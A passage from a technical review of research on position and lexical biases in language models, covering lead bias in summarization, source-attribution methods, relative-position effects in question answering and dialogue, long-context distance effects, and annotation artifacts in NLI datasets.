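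Chhabra and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-13B and Dolly-v2-7B on four datasets, without fine-tuning. On CNN/DM and another news dataset, both the human summaries and the models favoured the opening, so the distances between them were small. The distances were also small on Reddit posts, except with Dolly. On XSum, however, the human summaries drew about evenly on the whole article, while the models relied heavily on its beginning. The researchers suggest this is probably because XSum summaries are only a sentence or two long. But Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, had a distance of just 0.015 on XSum, so a model can write a one-sentence summary without relying heavily on the opening.

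The clearest sign of a learned shortcut in their results came when they fine-tuned two older models, BART and Pegasus, on each dataset in turn. The distance was small when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and large otherwise. The models had apparently learned which parts of a document the human summaries in their training set drew on, and kept to those parts on other datasets.

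ROUGE scores wouldn't have exposed the bias. On XSum, the models with larger distances had higher ROUGE scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, while on Reddit the correlation was about −0.8. These correlations come from only five models, but a high ROUGE score clearly doesn't guarantee balanced coverage.

### Source attribution

All these distances depend on source attribution, which usually takes five steps:

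1. Split the document and the summary into sentences.
2. Score how well each summary sentence matches each document sentence.
3. Decide which matches count as sources, either the best one or all above some threshold.
4. Turn the place of each source into a relative position, from 0 at the start of the document to 1 at the end.
5. Do the same for the human summaries and compare.

The result can depend on the scoring in step 2. Many researchers have used bigram matching, which counts the two-word sequences the sentences share. Ravaut and colleagues (2024), for example, divided source documents into 20 equal parts and counted the summary's bigrams in each. They found that models used the beginning and end more than the middle. Chhabra and colleagues used TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

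Methods like these have trouble with paraphrases. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary sentence saying that prominent Liberal Democrats had lost three strongholds in the Scottish Highlands. Human annotators traced it to the first and fourth sentences of the article, which describe the party's defeats. Bigram matching chose the ninth, which also names the Liberal Democrats but only reports someone saying that they should hold their heads high.

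Rahimi and colleagues instead use a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads a summary sentence and a document sentence together and returns a single similarity score. Reading them together lets attention connect "defeat" in one with "lost" in the other. For each summary sentence, they rank the document sentences by score and find the largest drop between consecutive scores. Sentences above the drop count as sources if their scores are also at least half a standard deviation above the mean. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest drop is after 0.8 and the threshold is about 0.62, so the first two sentences count. If no sentence qualifies, they use the one with the highest score.

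They checked the method against human annotations of 2,000 summaries from XSum and CNN/DM. Precision is the share of the method's chosen sentences that the annotators also chose.

| Method | Precision, XSum | Precision, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram matching | 50% | 59% |
| BERTScore (compares word vectors) | 69% | 72% |
| Cross-encoder | 78% | 78% |

Bigram matching found too few sources at the beginning of documents and too many at the end, so part of the apparent preference for endings in earlier research may be measurement error. But precision doesn't account for the sources that a method misses. In the Liberal Democrat example, the cross-encoder found the fourth sentence and missed the first, yet its precision was 100%. If it often missed opening sentences, models' sources would appear to be later in the document than they are. Overall, though, the distribution of source positions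 it found was close to the annotators', with a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 on XSum and 0.07 on CNN/DM.

Chhabra and colleagues checked their choice of method by replacing TF-IDF with ROUGE-1, and the distance for Llama-2 on Reddit moved only from 0.044 to 0.046. This check is weak because both methods count shared words and so miss the same paraphrases.

On XSum the two studies contradict each other, even though both tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and asked it for a single sentence. When TF-IDF is used for attribution, human summaries draw evenly on the article and the models draw too much on its beginning. With the cross-encoder, human summaries favour early text (mean position 0.31), and GPT-3.5-Turbo draws on later text than they do (mean 0.37). The difference in attribution method is the most likely cause. Since the cross-encoder agrees better with human annotators, the lead bias that Chhabra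 and colleagues found on XSum is doubtful.

### Is a preference for early text a fault?

Rahimi and colleagues found the same shift towards later text in all five of their models. On CNN/DM, the mean position was 0.32 for human summaries and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the models, a shift of 0.041 to 0.098. The shifts were similar on XSum and smaller on SAMSum, a dataset of chat dialogues. They conclude that the models choose content sensibly and adapt to the structure of each document, and that this adaptation accounts for most of what others call position bias.

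The shift is evidence against a general lead bias in news summaries, but it isn't much larger than the cross-encoder's own error of 0.07 on CNN/DM. Some of that error should cancel out because the same method measures both the human and the model summaries, unless models paraphrase differently from people. A shift away from human choices in either direction is still position bias under the definition of Chhabra and colleagues. Rahimi and colleagues call the shift more balanced, but a more balanced summary of a news article can include more minor details.

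An average position also doesn't show whether a model uses the middle of a document. If people draw evenly on four segments and a model takes half its sentences from the first and half from the last, both have the same average position, although the model takes nothing from the middle. This weakens one of their main arguments. On Multi-News, where each input is a set of news articles, they take median positions near 0.5 as evidence that models use the middle, but the model in this example would also have a median near the centre.

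The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, provides better evidence. On Multi-News it was between 0.022 and 0.028 for four of the five models, so these models drew on almost the same positions as people did. For Mistral-7B it was 0.216. However, the prompt told the models to summarize each article, which makes it hard to skip the middle ones.

The results on scientific papers fit Rahimi and colleagues' interpretation less well. Mistral took 38% of its summary content from the first fifth of a paper, compared with 27% for the human summaries, and GPT-3.5's summaries also differed clearly from the human ones. In an appendix, Rahimi and colleagues attribute these gaps to models using too little of the middle sections. On government reports, GPT-3.5 matched the human distribution almost perfectly. They take this contrast as a sign that models adapt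 to the type of document, but it could equally mean that the bias appears only on some types.

#### Changing the order

A better test is to reorder texts that don't depend on each other, as in the invariance definition. Rahimi and colleagues joined pairs of unrelated documents, asked for a summary of both, and then swapped the documents. They used 500 examples from each of three datasets.

Rahimi and colleagues first counted how many sentences of a document each model used when the document came first and when it came second. The difference was significant in 13 of 15 comparisons, and in 11 of those 13 the model used more of the document when it came second. Mistral went from 4.58 sentences to 5.42 on CNN/DM, an increase of 18%. Llama-3.2-1B used fewer sentences on SAMSum, going from 3.41 to 2.58. That drop of about a quarter is large when only the order is different, though Rahimi and colleagues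 call these effects modest.

They also tested whether the models took sentences from the same places *within* each document. They found no significant change in 27 of 30 comparisons, which they describe as 90% positional stability. But a test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that there is none. If a coin lands heads 58 times in 100 tosses, the result isn't significant, but it doesn't prove that the coin is fair. To show stability, they would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore and show that the data rule out anything larger. Their test also compares average positions, which has the weakness already described. And because they used only two documents, they couldn't test whether the models neglect documents in the middle.

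*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three articles of similar length, with one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. Every article therefore came first, second and third equally often, so differences in content can't explain an effect of position.

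The overviews were closer to whichever article came first, by an average of 0.021 to 0.038 in BERTScore, for all three viewpoints. This happened even though the prompt asked for fair treatment of all sides. The second and third positions didn't differ significantly. Position explained between 4% and 7% of the variation in the scores. ROUGE-L and SummaC, a measure of factual consistency, showed no significant effect, perhaps because an overview of about 200 words rarely repeats an article's wording or details. The evidence is therefore limited to one measure, one model and one topic.

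#### Accuracy about the middle

A model may use the middle of a document and still misreport what it says. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary says. They used the automatic checker MiniCheck to compare each summary sentence with every document or section in the input, and assigned the sentence to the one that supported it best. The faithfulness for each position is the average score of the sentences assigned to it. A summary with one accurate sentence about each of five documents gets full marks for all five positions.

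On scientific papers and on sets of news articles, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. Wan and colleagues also replaced MiniCheck's assignments with those of a trained alignment model and found the same U shape. Bigram matching therefore can't be the whole explanation for why the middle is neglected, as Rahimi and colleagues suggest. But the checker agreed with human judgments of faithfulness only 63.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

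The middle of a scientific paper may also be harder to summarize. To separate content from position, Wan and colleagues ranked the documents in each input by similarity to the human summary, then had GPT-4o summarize them with the most important ones at the start, middle or end. The table gives the faithfulness of the whole summary.

| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
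|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (abstracts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle, but this was true of only two of the five datasets. On both kinds of scientific paper, the middle gave the best score. Their conclusion rests on the average change from the original order, which was largest for the middle (4.3 points, against 3.4 and 3.2 for the other positions). This average ignores the direction of the change, so the improvements on papers count as evidence of harm. Much of the U shape on papers is probably due to what their middle sections contain.

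The result on SummHay is the opposite of lead bias and is much harder to explain away. SummHay's inputs average nearly 88,000 words, and moving the important documents from the start to the end raised faithfulness by 21.9 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the end once an input is long enough.

Telling GPT-4o to pay special attention to one part of the input helped with the beginning and the end, but with the middle on only two datasets. Summarizing each document separately and merging the results produced less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt.

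These experiments support part of Rahimi and colleagues' argument. In an ordinary news article, position carries information, so a model may be right to favour the opening. But the order of unrelated documents carries no information, and it still changed the output of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small models. This sensitivity to order is a fault, though often a small one, and the bias doesn't always favour the beginning. All these models are now old, and four of the five that Rahimi and colleagues tested have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Other research has found position bias to be worse in models of that size.

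### Lead bias in summaries of dialogue

Conversations, unlike news articles, aren't organized to put the most important information first. A meeting may reach its main decision after an hour, and a customer may mention the real problem halfway through a call. For *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) collected 2,773 conversations in English and French, from short chats to council meetings, and measured position bias without using human summaries.

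Their method looks for what a summary leaves out. It compares every sentence of the conversation with every summary sentence and keeps the best match. Conversation sentences whose match is more than one standard deviation below the average count as skipped. If the skipped sentences are mostly late, the summary has a leading bias, and if they are mostly early, it has a recency bias. For a conversation of *n* sentences, of which *k* are skipped, the leading score is

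$$B_l = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_i \, \frac{\ln(pos_i + 2)/\ln(n+1)}{\ln(i+2)/\ln(k+1)}$$

Here *pos<sub>i</sub>* is the place of the skipped sentence in the conversation, counted from 0, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight that depends on its length. The recency score *B<sub>r</sub>* is the same with the positions counted from the end. The larger score gives the direction of the bias. Its magnitude, with *T* for the number of tokens in the conversation, is

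$$B_{\text{magnitude}} = |B_l - B_r| \cdot \ln(e + T)$$

If a summary skips the last three of ten equally long sentences, *B<sub>l</sub>* is 0.45 and *B<sub>r</sub>* is 0.19, so the bias is leading. For a conversation of 200 tokens, the magnitude of this bias is about 1.4.

Sun and colleagues checked the measure on artificial summaries made from the first part of each conversation, the last part, or random sentences in between. The summaries made from random sentences should be neutral. The table gives some of their results for short English conversations, as the percentage of summaries that the method put in each category.

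| Summary | Magnitude | Leading | Recency | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 35% of the conversation | 1.55 | 82.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Last 35% | 1.51 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 10.5 |
| Random 35% from the middle | 1.96 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.57 | 46.7 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.49 | 61.2 | 29.2 | 9.5 |

In this test, the measure identifies the direction of bias fairly well but not its magnitude. Neutral summaries score between 1.86 and 1.96, depending on how much text they include, while summaries that contain only the beginning of the document score between 1.45 and 1.55. The neutral summaries should have the lower scores because they are less biased.

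Sun and colleagues nevertheless report far smaller magnitudes for the neutral summaries. In that comparison, they average the leading and recency scores over all conversations before subtracting. The neutral summaries lean one way or the other at random, so their errors cancel in this calculation but add up when the magnitude is taken for each summary before averaging. For example, differences of +0.5 and −0.5 average to 0, but their magnitudes average to 0.5.

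The weights probably contribute to the problem. They grow exponentially with sentence length, so a skipped sentence of 20 words counts about 22,000 times as much as one of 10. In practice, the longest skipped sentence almost entirely determines the score, and that sentence can be anywhere in the document.

Sun and colleagues also find that bias nearly disappears in long conversations. The models' magnitudes fall from between 1.34 and 1.62 in short conversations to about 0.03 in the longest. But the score shrinks as the number of skipped sentences grows, because the formula divides by *k* even though the weights already add up to 1. Summaries made from only the first 35% of a conversation show the same decline, from 1.55 to 0.09, though their bias is equally extreme at every length. Sun and colleagues also warn that the models may just be summarizing long conversations badly.

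In short English conversations, all ten open models had a leading bias more often than a recency bias, and GPT-4o had a leading bias in 61.2% of its summaries. In long conversations and in French, the two biases were about equally common for most models. Favouring early turns may not be a fault, because people often say at the start of a conversation what it is about. Without human summaries for comparison, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that favours the opening for this reason from one that would favour it anyway.

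## Relative position bias and answers at unfamiliar distances

Lead bias concerns position relative to the beginning of the document, while relative position bias concerns the answer's distance from a reference point that changes from question to question. Some researchers measure this distance from a word that the question shares with the text, and others measure it from the previous answer in a conversation.

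### Distance from the nearest shared word

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, study extractive question answering on SQuAD. They number the words of the text from 0 and write *s* and *e* for the positions of the answer's first and last words. If the word at position *j* also appears in the question, its distance from the answer is

$$f(j, s, e) = \begin{cases} j - s & \text{if } j < s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \le j \le e \\ j - e & \text{if } j > e \end{cases}$$

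With *D* for the set of these distances over all shared words, the relative position of the answer is the one closest to zero:

$$d = \operatorname*{argmin}_{d' \in D} |d'|$$

The distance *d* is negative when the nearest shared word comes before the answer, positive when it comes after, and 0 when the answer itself contains a word from the question. Shinoda and colleagues leave out the few questions where the nearest shared words on either side are equally far from the answer.

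One of their examples is the question "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?" The text reads "The other magazine, The Juggler, is released twice a year", and the answer, "twice", is at position 7. The shared words are "The" at 0 and 3, "Juggler" at 4 and "is" at 5. Their distances are −7, −4, −3 and −2, so *d* is −2.

In the other example, the question is what year Notre Dame first granted doctorates. The text begins "This changed in 1924". The answer is at position 3 and the shared word "in" is at position 2, so *d* is −1. More informative shared words, "Doctorate" and "degrees", come at least seven words after the answer and don't affect *d*. Shinoda and colleagues deliberately count words like "in" because they can be useful clues too.

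In SQuAD and three other question-answering datasets, most values of *d* are close to zero. A model could therefore learn to search next to the shared words.

To test this, they made four skewed training sets from SQuAD: 33,256 questions with *d* ≤ −1, 30,003 with |*d*| = 1, 21,266 with *d* = 0 and 25,191 with *d* ≥ 1. They fine-tuned BERT on each set and measured F1 separately for each distance. Bold marks the distances that occurred in training, and the debiased rows give results for a remedy discussed below.

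| Training of BERT | *d* ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *d* ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | **82.19** | **90.82** | **90.25** | **86.47** | **92.49** | **90.14** | **81.43** |
| Only *d* ≤ −1 | **78.17** | **88.34** | **88.38** | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 | 69.54 |
| Same, debiased | **77.00** | **86.72** | **86.25** | 74.26 | 82.66 | 82.81 | 75.94 |
| Only \|*d*\| = 1 | 65.62 | 77.69 | **88.70** | 69.96 | **90.88** | 80.84 | 66.42 |
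| Same, debiased | 73.76 | 80.63 | **86.10** | 74.50 | **89.64** | 82.98 | 72.04 |
| Only *d* = 0 | 60.75 | 67.94 | 73.11 | **82.85** | 67.72 | 64.74 | 52.88 |
| Same, debiased | 65.09 | 70.47 | 72.51 | **81.32** | 68.29 | 68.47 | 59.54 |
| Only *d* ≥ 1 | 68.03 | 74.63 | 74.08 | 63.21 | **90.28** | **89.44** | **75.42** |
| Same, debiased | 71.17 | 80.41 | 79.97 | 71.33 | **87.53** | **84.33** | **74.24** |

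After training on *d* ≤ −1, BERT scored 71.62 on questions with *d* = 1, compared with 92.49 after training on the full set. This loss of 21 points is larger than the 12-point loss at *d* ≥ 3, even though an answer with *d* = 1 is right next to a shared word, but on the opposite side from the training answers. BERT had apparently learned to look to the right of shared words, as the paper's title suggests, so direction mattered as well as distance. After training on the |*d*| = 1 set, where answers occurred on both sides, the losses grew with distance, from 13 points at *d* = −2 to 17 at *d* ≤ −3.

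The skewed training sets are also much smaller than the full one, and this experiment had no random sample of the same size for comparison, unlike Ko and colleagues' experiment with first sentences. But BERT lost only about two points at *d* = −1, a distance included in its training set, so the set's smaller size explains little of the 21-point loss.

The evidence for a bias from ordinary SQuAD training is weaker. When trained on the full set, BERT scores eight or more points lower at distances of three words or more than at one or two, and Shinoda and colleagues link this to how rare such distances are. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the |*d*| = 1 questions are divided between two distances, at least one of which is rarer than *d* = 0, yet BERT scores higher on both. Debiasing on the full set also left the scores at long distances almost unchanged (82.48 and 81.21), so those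 questions may simply be harder.

### Debiasing with a position-only model

The remedy combines Learned-Mixin with a new bias-only model, the position-only model. This is a second BERT whose input is a row of ones and zeros instead of words, with 1 for each word of the text that also appears in the question. For the *Juggler* sentence, the row begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the last of these zeros marks the answer. Without the words themselves, the model can predict an answer only from the pattern of shared words and whatever it learns about early and late positions. It learns from the training set which distances are common, so researchers don't have to know this in advance.

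After training on *d* ≤ −1, debiasing raised F1 at *d* = 1 from 71.62 to 82.66, recovering just over half of what BERT had lost. It raised F1 by about six points at the other unfamiliar distances and lowered it by one to two points at familiar ones. After training on *d* ≥ 1, the drop at familiar distances reached five points at *d* = 2. For the set with *d* = 0, debiasing had almost no effect on answers one word away.

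Shinoda and colleagues also tried a fixed rule as the bias-only model, giving equal probability to every word next to a shared word on the side where the training answers are. They report that the position-only model generalizes better to unfamiliar distances. Their printed formula for the fixed rule reverses the two sides. For *d* ≤ −1, it favours the word before each shared word, although the answers at these distances come after it.

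The scores suggest that the code had the same error. With the rule and the plain product of experts, F1 at *d* = 1 fell to 25.23, as expected if the main model had to learn to reject words just before a shared word. Training on *d* ≥ 1 produced the mirror image, with F1 falling to 29.08 at *d* = −1. The comparison is therefore reliable only for the two training sets where the sides don't matter. The position-only model did better after training on *d* = 0, but for |*d*| = 1 the rule was about as good or better.

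Shinoda and colleagues also trained on all of SQuAD and tested on questions that share no words with the text. Debiasing raised F1 on these questions from 67.11 to 80.44 and lowered it by only 0.57 points on the others. But only 15 questions shared no words with the text, so two of them going from 0 to 100 would account for the whole gain. The researchers themselves call the conclusion unreliable. Even a larger sample would reveal little about relative position, because *d* has no value when there are no shared words.

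### Distance from the previous answer

Liu and colleagues credit Shinoda and colleagues with the finding that models do worse at unfamiliar relative positions, but define relative position differently. In their dialogue tasks, it is the number of sentences from the grounded utterance of the previous answer to that of the current one:

$$r = \text{position}(\text{current}) - \text{position}(\text{previous})$$

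They illustrate it with a document about Cito Gaston, who managed the Toronto Blue Jays baseball team. The first question is what happened in the World Series, and its answer comes from sentence 4. The next question is "What else did Cito do?" The reference answer, that Gaston had worked with players individually, comes from sentence 1, so *r* is 1 − 4 = −3. The fine-tuned model instead answered that he was the first African-American manager to win a World Series, which comes from sentence 5 (*r* = +1). A model fine-tuned with their debiasing method gave the reference answer.

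The example is better evidence of a preference for nearby text than of a mistake. Winning the World Series is a good answer to "What else did Cito do?", but it gets a low ROUGE-L score because it shares few words with the reference.

Their example about the War of 1812 is clearer. The previous answer is in sentence 1, and the next question is whose side the United States was on at first. The correct answer, that it was neutral, is in sentence 4 (*r* = 3). The fine-tuned model wrongly answered "Britain", from sentence 3 (*r* = 2), which is closer to the previous answer. But *r* = 2 was also an unfamiliar distance, because they fine-tuned the model only on questions with *r* = 0 or 1.

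Liu and colleagues also report that 80% of the improvement from fine-tuning on CANARD, one of their dialogue datasets, comes from distances 0 to 2. About 59% of the test questions have *r* = 0 or 1, so if the 80% is a share of the total gain, more than half of the gain would come from short distances even if the model improved equally at every distance. They call the base model's ROUGE-L robust, although it varied by up to a factor of two, between 0.2 and 0.4, across almost all distances.

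### Whether one definition supports the other

| | Shinoda and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Nearest word shared with the question | Sentence behind the previous answer |
| Unit | Words | Sentences |
| Depends on word overlap | Yes | No |
| Needs a conversation | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a negative value | Answer comes after the reference point | Answer comes before the reference point |

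The two distances can vary independently. The question "What else did Cito do?" shares no words with the reference answer. If it shares none with the rest of the sentence either, *d* has no value, while *r* is −3. Two answers in the same sentence have *r* = 0, but each can be next to a shared word or twenty words away from one. A model could have a strong bias under one definition and none under the other. The findings of Shinoda and colleagues support only the general idea that a model can learn a skew in how far answers are from some reference point. They aren't evidence that dialogue models use the previous answer as that point.

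Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019) test that directly in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*. They used QuAC and CoQA, the datasets from which Liu and colleagues' question-answering datasets, CANARD and CoQAR, come. They measured the number of words between consecutive answers and found that it is usually small in both datasets. The models they tested normally receive the text with every word from a previous answer marked.

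They first trained models with these marks but without the previous questions or the text of previous answers. On QuAC, FlowQA, a network designed for conversations, scored 62.4 F1 in this condition, compared with 64.4 with the whole conversation and 54.1 with none. Position alone therefore accounted for 8.3 of the 10.3 points that the conversation added for FlowQA, and 6.9 of the 8.3 points it added for BERT.

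They then increased the distance between answers without adding new information, by repeating the sentence that contained the previous answer. In a passage about the actor Gary Oldman, the previous answer was that he played Sirius Black in the Harry Potter films, and the next answer, his role in *Batman Begins*, followed directly. When they repeated the Sirius Black sentence in between, both FlowQA and BERT chose the repeated sentence.

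| Dataset and model | Original text | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| QuAC, FlowQA | 64.4 | 53.3 |
| Same, trained without position marks | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| QuAC, BERT | 63.6 | 55.3 |
| Same, trained without position marks | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| CoQA, FlowQA | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Same, trained without position marks | 76.8 | 72.4 |

On QuAC, the models with position marks lost eight to eleven points, while the models without them lost only about two. Repetition might confuse any reader, but most of the loss in the models with marks must therefore come from reliance on the previous answer's position. On CoQA, the loss was almost the same with and without the marks, so there is little sign of such reliance.

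Chiang and colleagues think the way QuAC was collected is part of the reason. The people who wrote its questions couldn't see the text, and about 11% of their questions just ask for anything else of interest, for which the next sentence is often a suitable answer. Liu and colleagues later found the same contrast, with fine-tuning favouring short distances far more on CANARD than on CoQAR.

These results support the dialogue definition much better than those of Shinoda and colleagues, but they also come from extractive models that have the previous answer marked in the document. A generative model gets the previous answer as text and has to locate it in the document before it can use the distance.

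### Distances between facts in long inputs

Research on newer models mostly tests them as released, without fine-tuning them on a skewed set of distances. It can therefore show that distance matters, but not that the model learned a shortcut. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, measured yet another distance, the one between ten relevant pieces of information in the same input. They kept the length fixed at about 32,000 tokens and spread the pieces out in 16 steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced over the whole input. For an input of *L* tokens with *n* relevant pieces, the gap at level *l* of *N* is

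$$\text{distance} = \frac{L}{n-1} \cdot \frac{l-1}{N-1}$$

With *n* = 10 and *N* = 16, the gap is zero at level 1, about 237 tokens at level 2 and about 3,560 at level 16. In one task, the model had to list every row in a large table that contained a given country. The results table shows the percentage of those rows it found.

| Model | Adjacent (level 1) | Level 2 | Evenly spaced (level 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
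| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

For most models, nearly all the drop in performance occurs at the first step, and increasing the gap fifteenfold after that makes little difference. This looks more like an advantage for adjacent rows, which the model can copy as one block, than an effect of distance. Gemini is an exception. Its performance declined steadily over the first few steps, to 78% at level 5. GPT-4o-mini found at least 96% of adjacent rows wherever they were in the table.

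Averaged over levels 2 to 16, Qwen2.5 7B found 45% of the rows and the 72B version found 74%. This is a substantial improvement, although Tian and colleagues conclude that larger models are only slightly better in this respect. GPT-4o-mini did better when the question appeared both before and after the table, averaging about 80% over the same levels, compared with 56% when the question appeared only after. With a causal mask, the rows can't attend to a question that comes later.

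The other two tasks provide little support for an effect of distance. In the task of finding ten relevant Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 100% when the passages were adjacent and 98% when they were evenly spaced. In code completion, scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. This variation may be noise, since each task started from only 15 to 20 hand-made examples.

The drop in the table task is position bias under the invariance definition because table rows are interchangeable. As with the U-shaped accuracy curve, it is unclear whether the drop is also a learned shortcut.

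### Distance and length in dialogue

In a conversation, distance is hard to separate from length, because every new turn moves the earlier ones further away and lengthens the input. In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models live commentary on basketball and ice hockey games, over about 33 turns per game. In one experiment, they asked about the first quarter of a game directly after it, then again after each later quarter. Most models became less accurate as the game went on, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed about the same. Each later quarter increased the distance to the first, but it also added commentary in which the models could find a wrong answer.

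Yang and colleagues' second experiment shows that dividing a text into more turns can by itself lower accuracy. They split the same commentary into 1, 10 or 20 turns, and accuracy generally fell as the number of turns rose, again except for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that the special tokens separating turns draw attention away from the content, but their evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

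*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) separates distance from conversation length better. It tests whether a model uses something the user mentioned earlier. In one conversation, a user preparing an event mentions loading a hatchback the next day and says that the work is finished. A good reply might suggest packing the car in reverse order of installation. Distance is the number of turns between the relevant detail and the user's final message. Almost all the final messages are in turns 8 to 10, so conversation length hardly varies, although distance does.

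Distance had no significant effect for 15 of 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 3.3 percentage points for each additional turn, or about 26 points over the full range of eight turns. With 16 models tested, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

The other 15 results don't rule out an effect of distance. For GPT-5.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.9 points per turn to a gain of 3.1. The estimate is negative for 13 of the 16 models, with an average loss of 0.9 points per turn, but the models all answered the same messages, so the estimates aren't independent. Many models also failed most of these messages at every distance, so their scores had little room to fall. Harfi and colleagues mostly located the earlier detail by matching words, so the distances themselves are uncertain.

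Ordinary conversations contain both short and long distances. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of the user turns they sampled referred to nothing earlier than the previous exchange. Giving a model only that exchange often preserved the quality of its answers. The other 60% referred to something older, so a model trained on such conversations would see many longer distances too.

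Much of the other evidence about long dialogues doesn't measure distance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models did 39% worse on average when the user revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. Most of the loss came from less reliable results, and models that made a mistake early on didn't recover. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a similar loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models. A clarification that changed neither the task nor the right answer lowered performance by another 4.4 points. The clarification pushed the original instructions further back, but it also gave the model more text to misinterpret. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were at least 85% accurate in every multi-turn condition.

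*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of the same problem. Models got about 60% of questions right over turns 1 to 5, but about 10% once a dialogue had passed turn 20. In dialogues whose questions never got harder, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% when a verified summary of the current state replaced it. The summary shortens the distance to the relevant facts, but it also removes the model's earlier mistakes and most of the text, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

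*Beyond Continuity* (2026) uses the term "position bias" for a different effect, in which models are worse at noticing a change of topic late in a conversation than early on. The decline was more gradual in reasoning models. The paper measures absolute position, as the number of turns before the change, rather than the distance between two related pieces of information. In *MT-Eval* (2024), all models except GPT-4 had trouble following an instruction from the start of a conversation as it grew longer, but the distance from the instruction increased along with the length of the conversation.

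Some of these losses may be unrelated to position. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the multi-turn drop to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it. If a user reveals a task in pieces, a model may guess the missing parts and then build on its guess, even if the pieces are close together.

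## Lexical bias from trigger words and word overlap

Lexical bias covers two behaviors that need separate tests. A model may react to a single trigger word, or it may answer "entailment" whenever most of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Most of the evidence for both comes from natural language inference (NLI), and Liu and colleagues tested lexical bias on two NLI datasets, SNLI and QNLI.

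### How annotators create trigger words

SNLI, the Stanford dataset, has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. The later MultiNLI dataset used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

Writing thousands of sentences this way encourages shortcuts, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) identified several. To write something true, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail like "tall" or "sad". To contradict the caption, they used a negation or described the people in the photo as sleeping, because sleeping rules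 out almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions for SNLI's annotators may have made this worse. Their example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailments in SNLI. The neutral example added the purpose "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses are typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses.

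If the cues come from writers' habits, more careful writers should leave fewer of them. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by lay people and another by experts. Models that saw only the hypotheses scored about 60% on the lay set and up to 14% lower on the expert set. However, the models had trained only on lay examples, so they would have missed any cues specific to the experts.

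GPT-4's hypotheses show similar patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses without their premises correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% of SNLI's.

### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues measure the link between a word *w* and a label *l* with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\operatorname{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

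PMI is 0 if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

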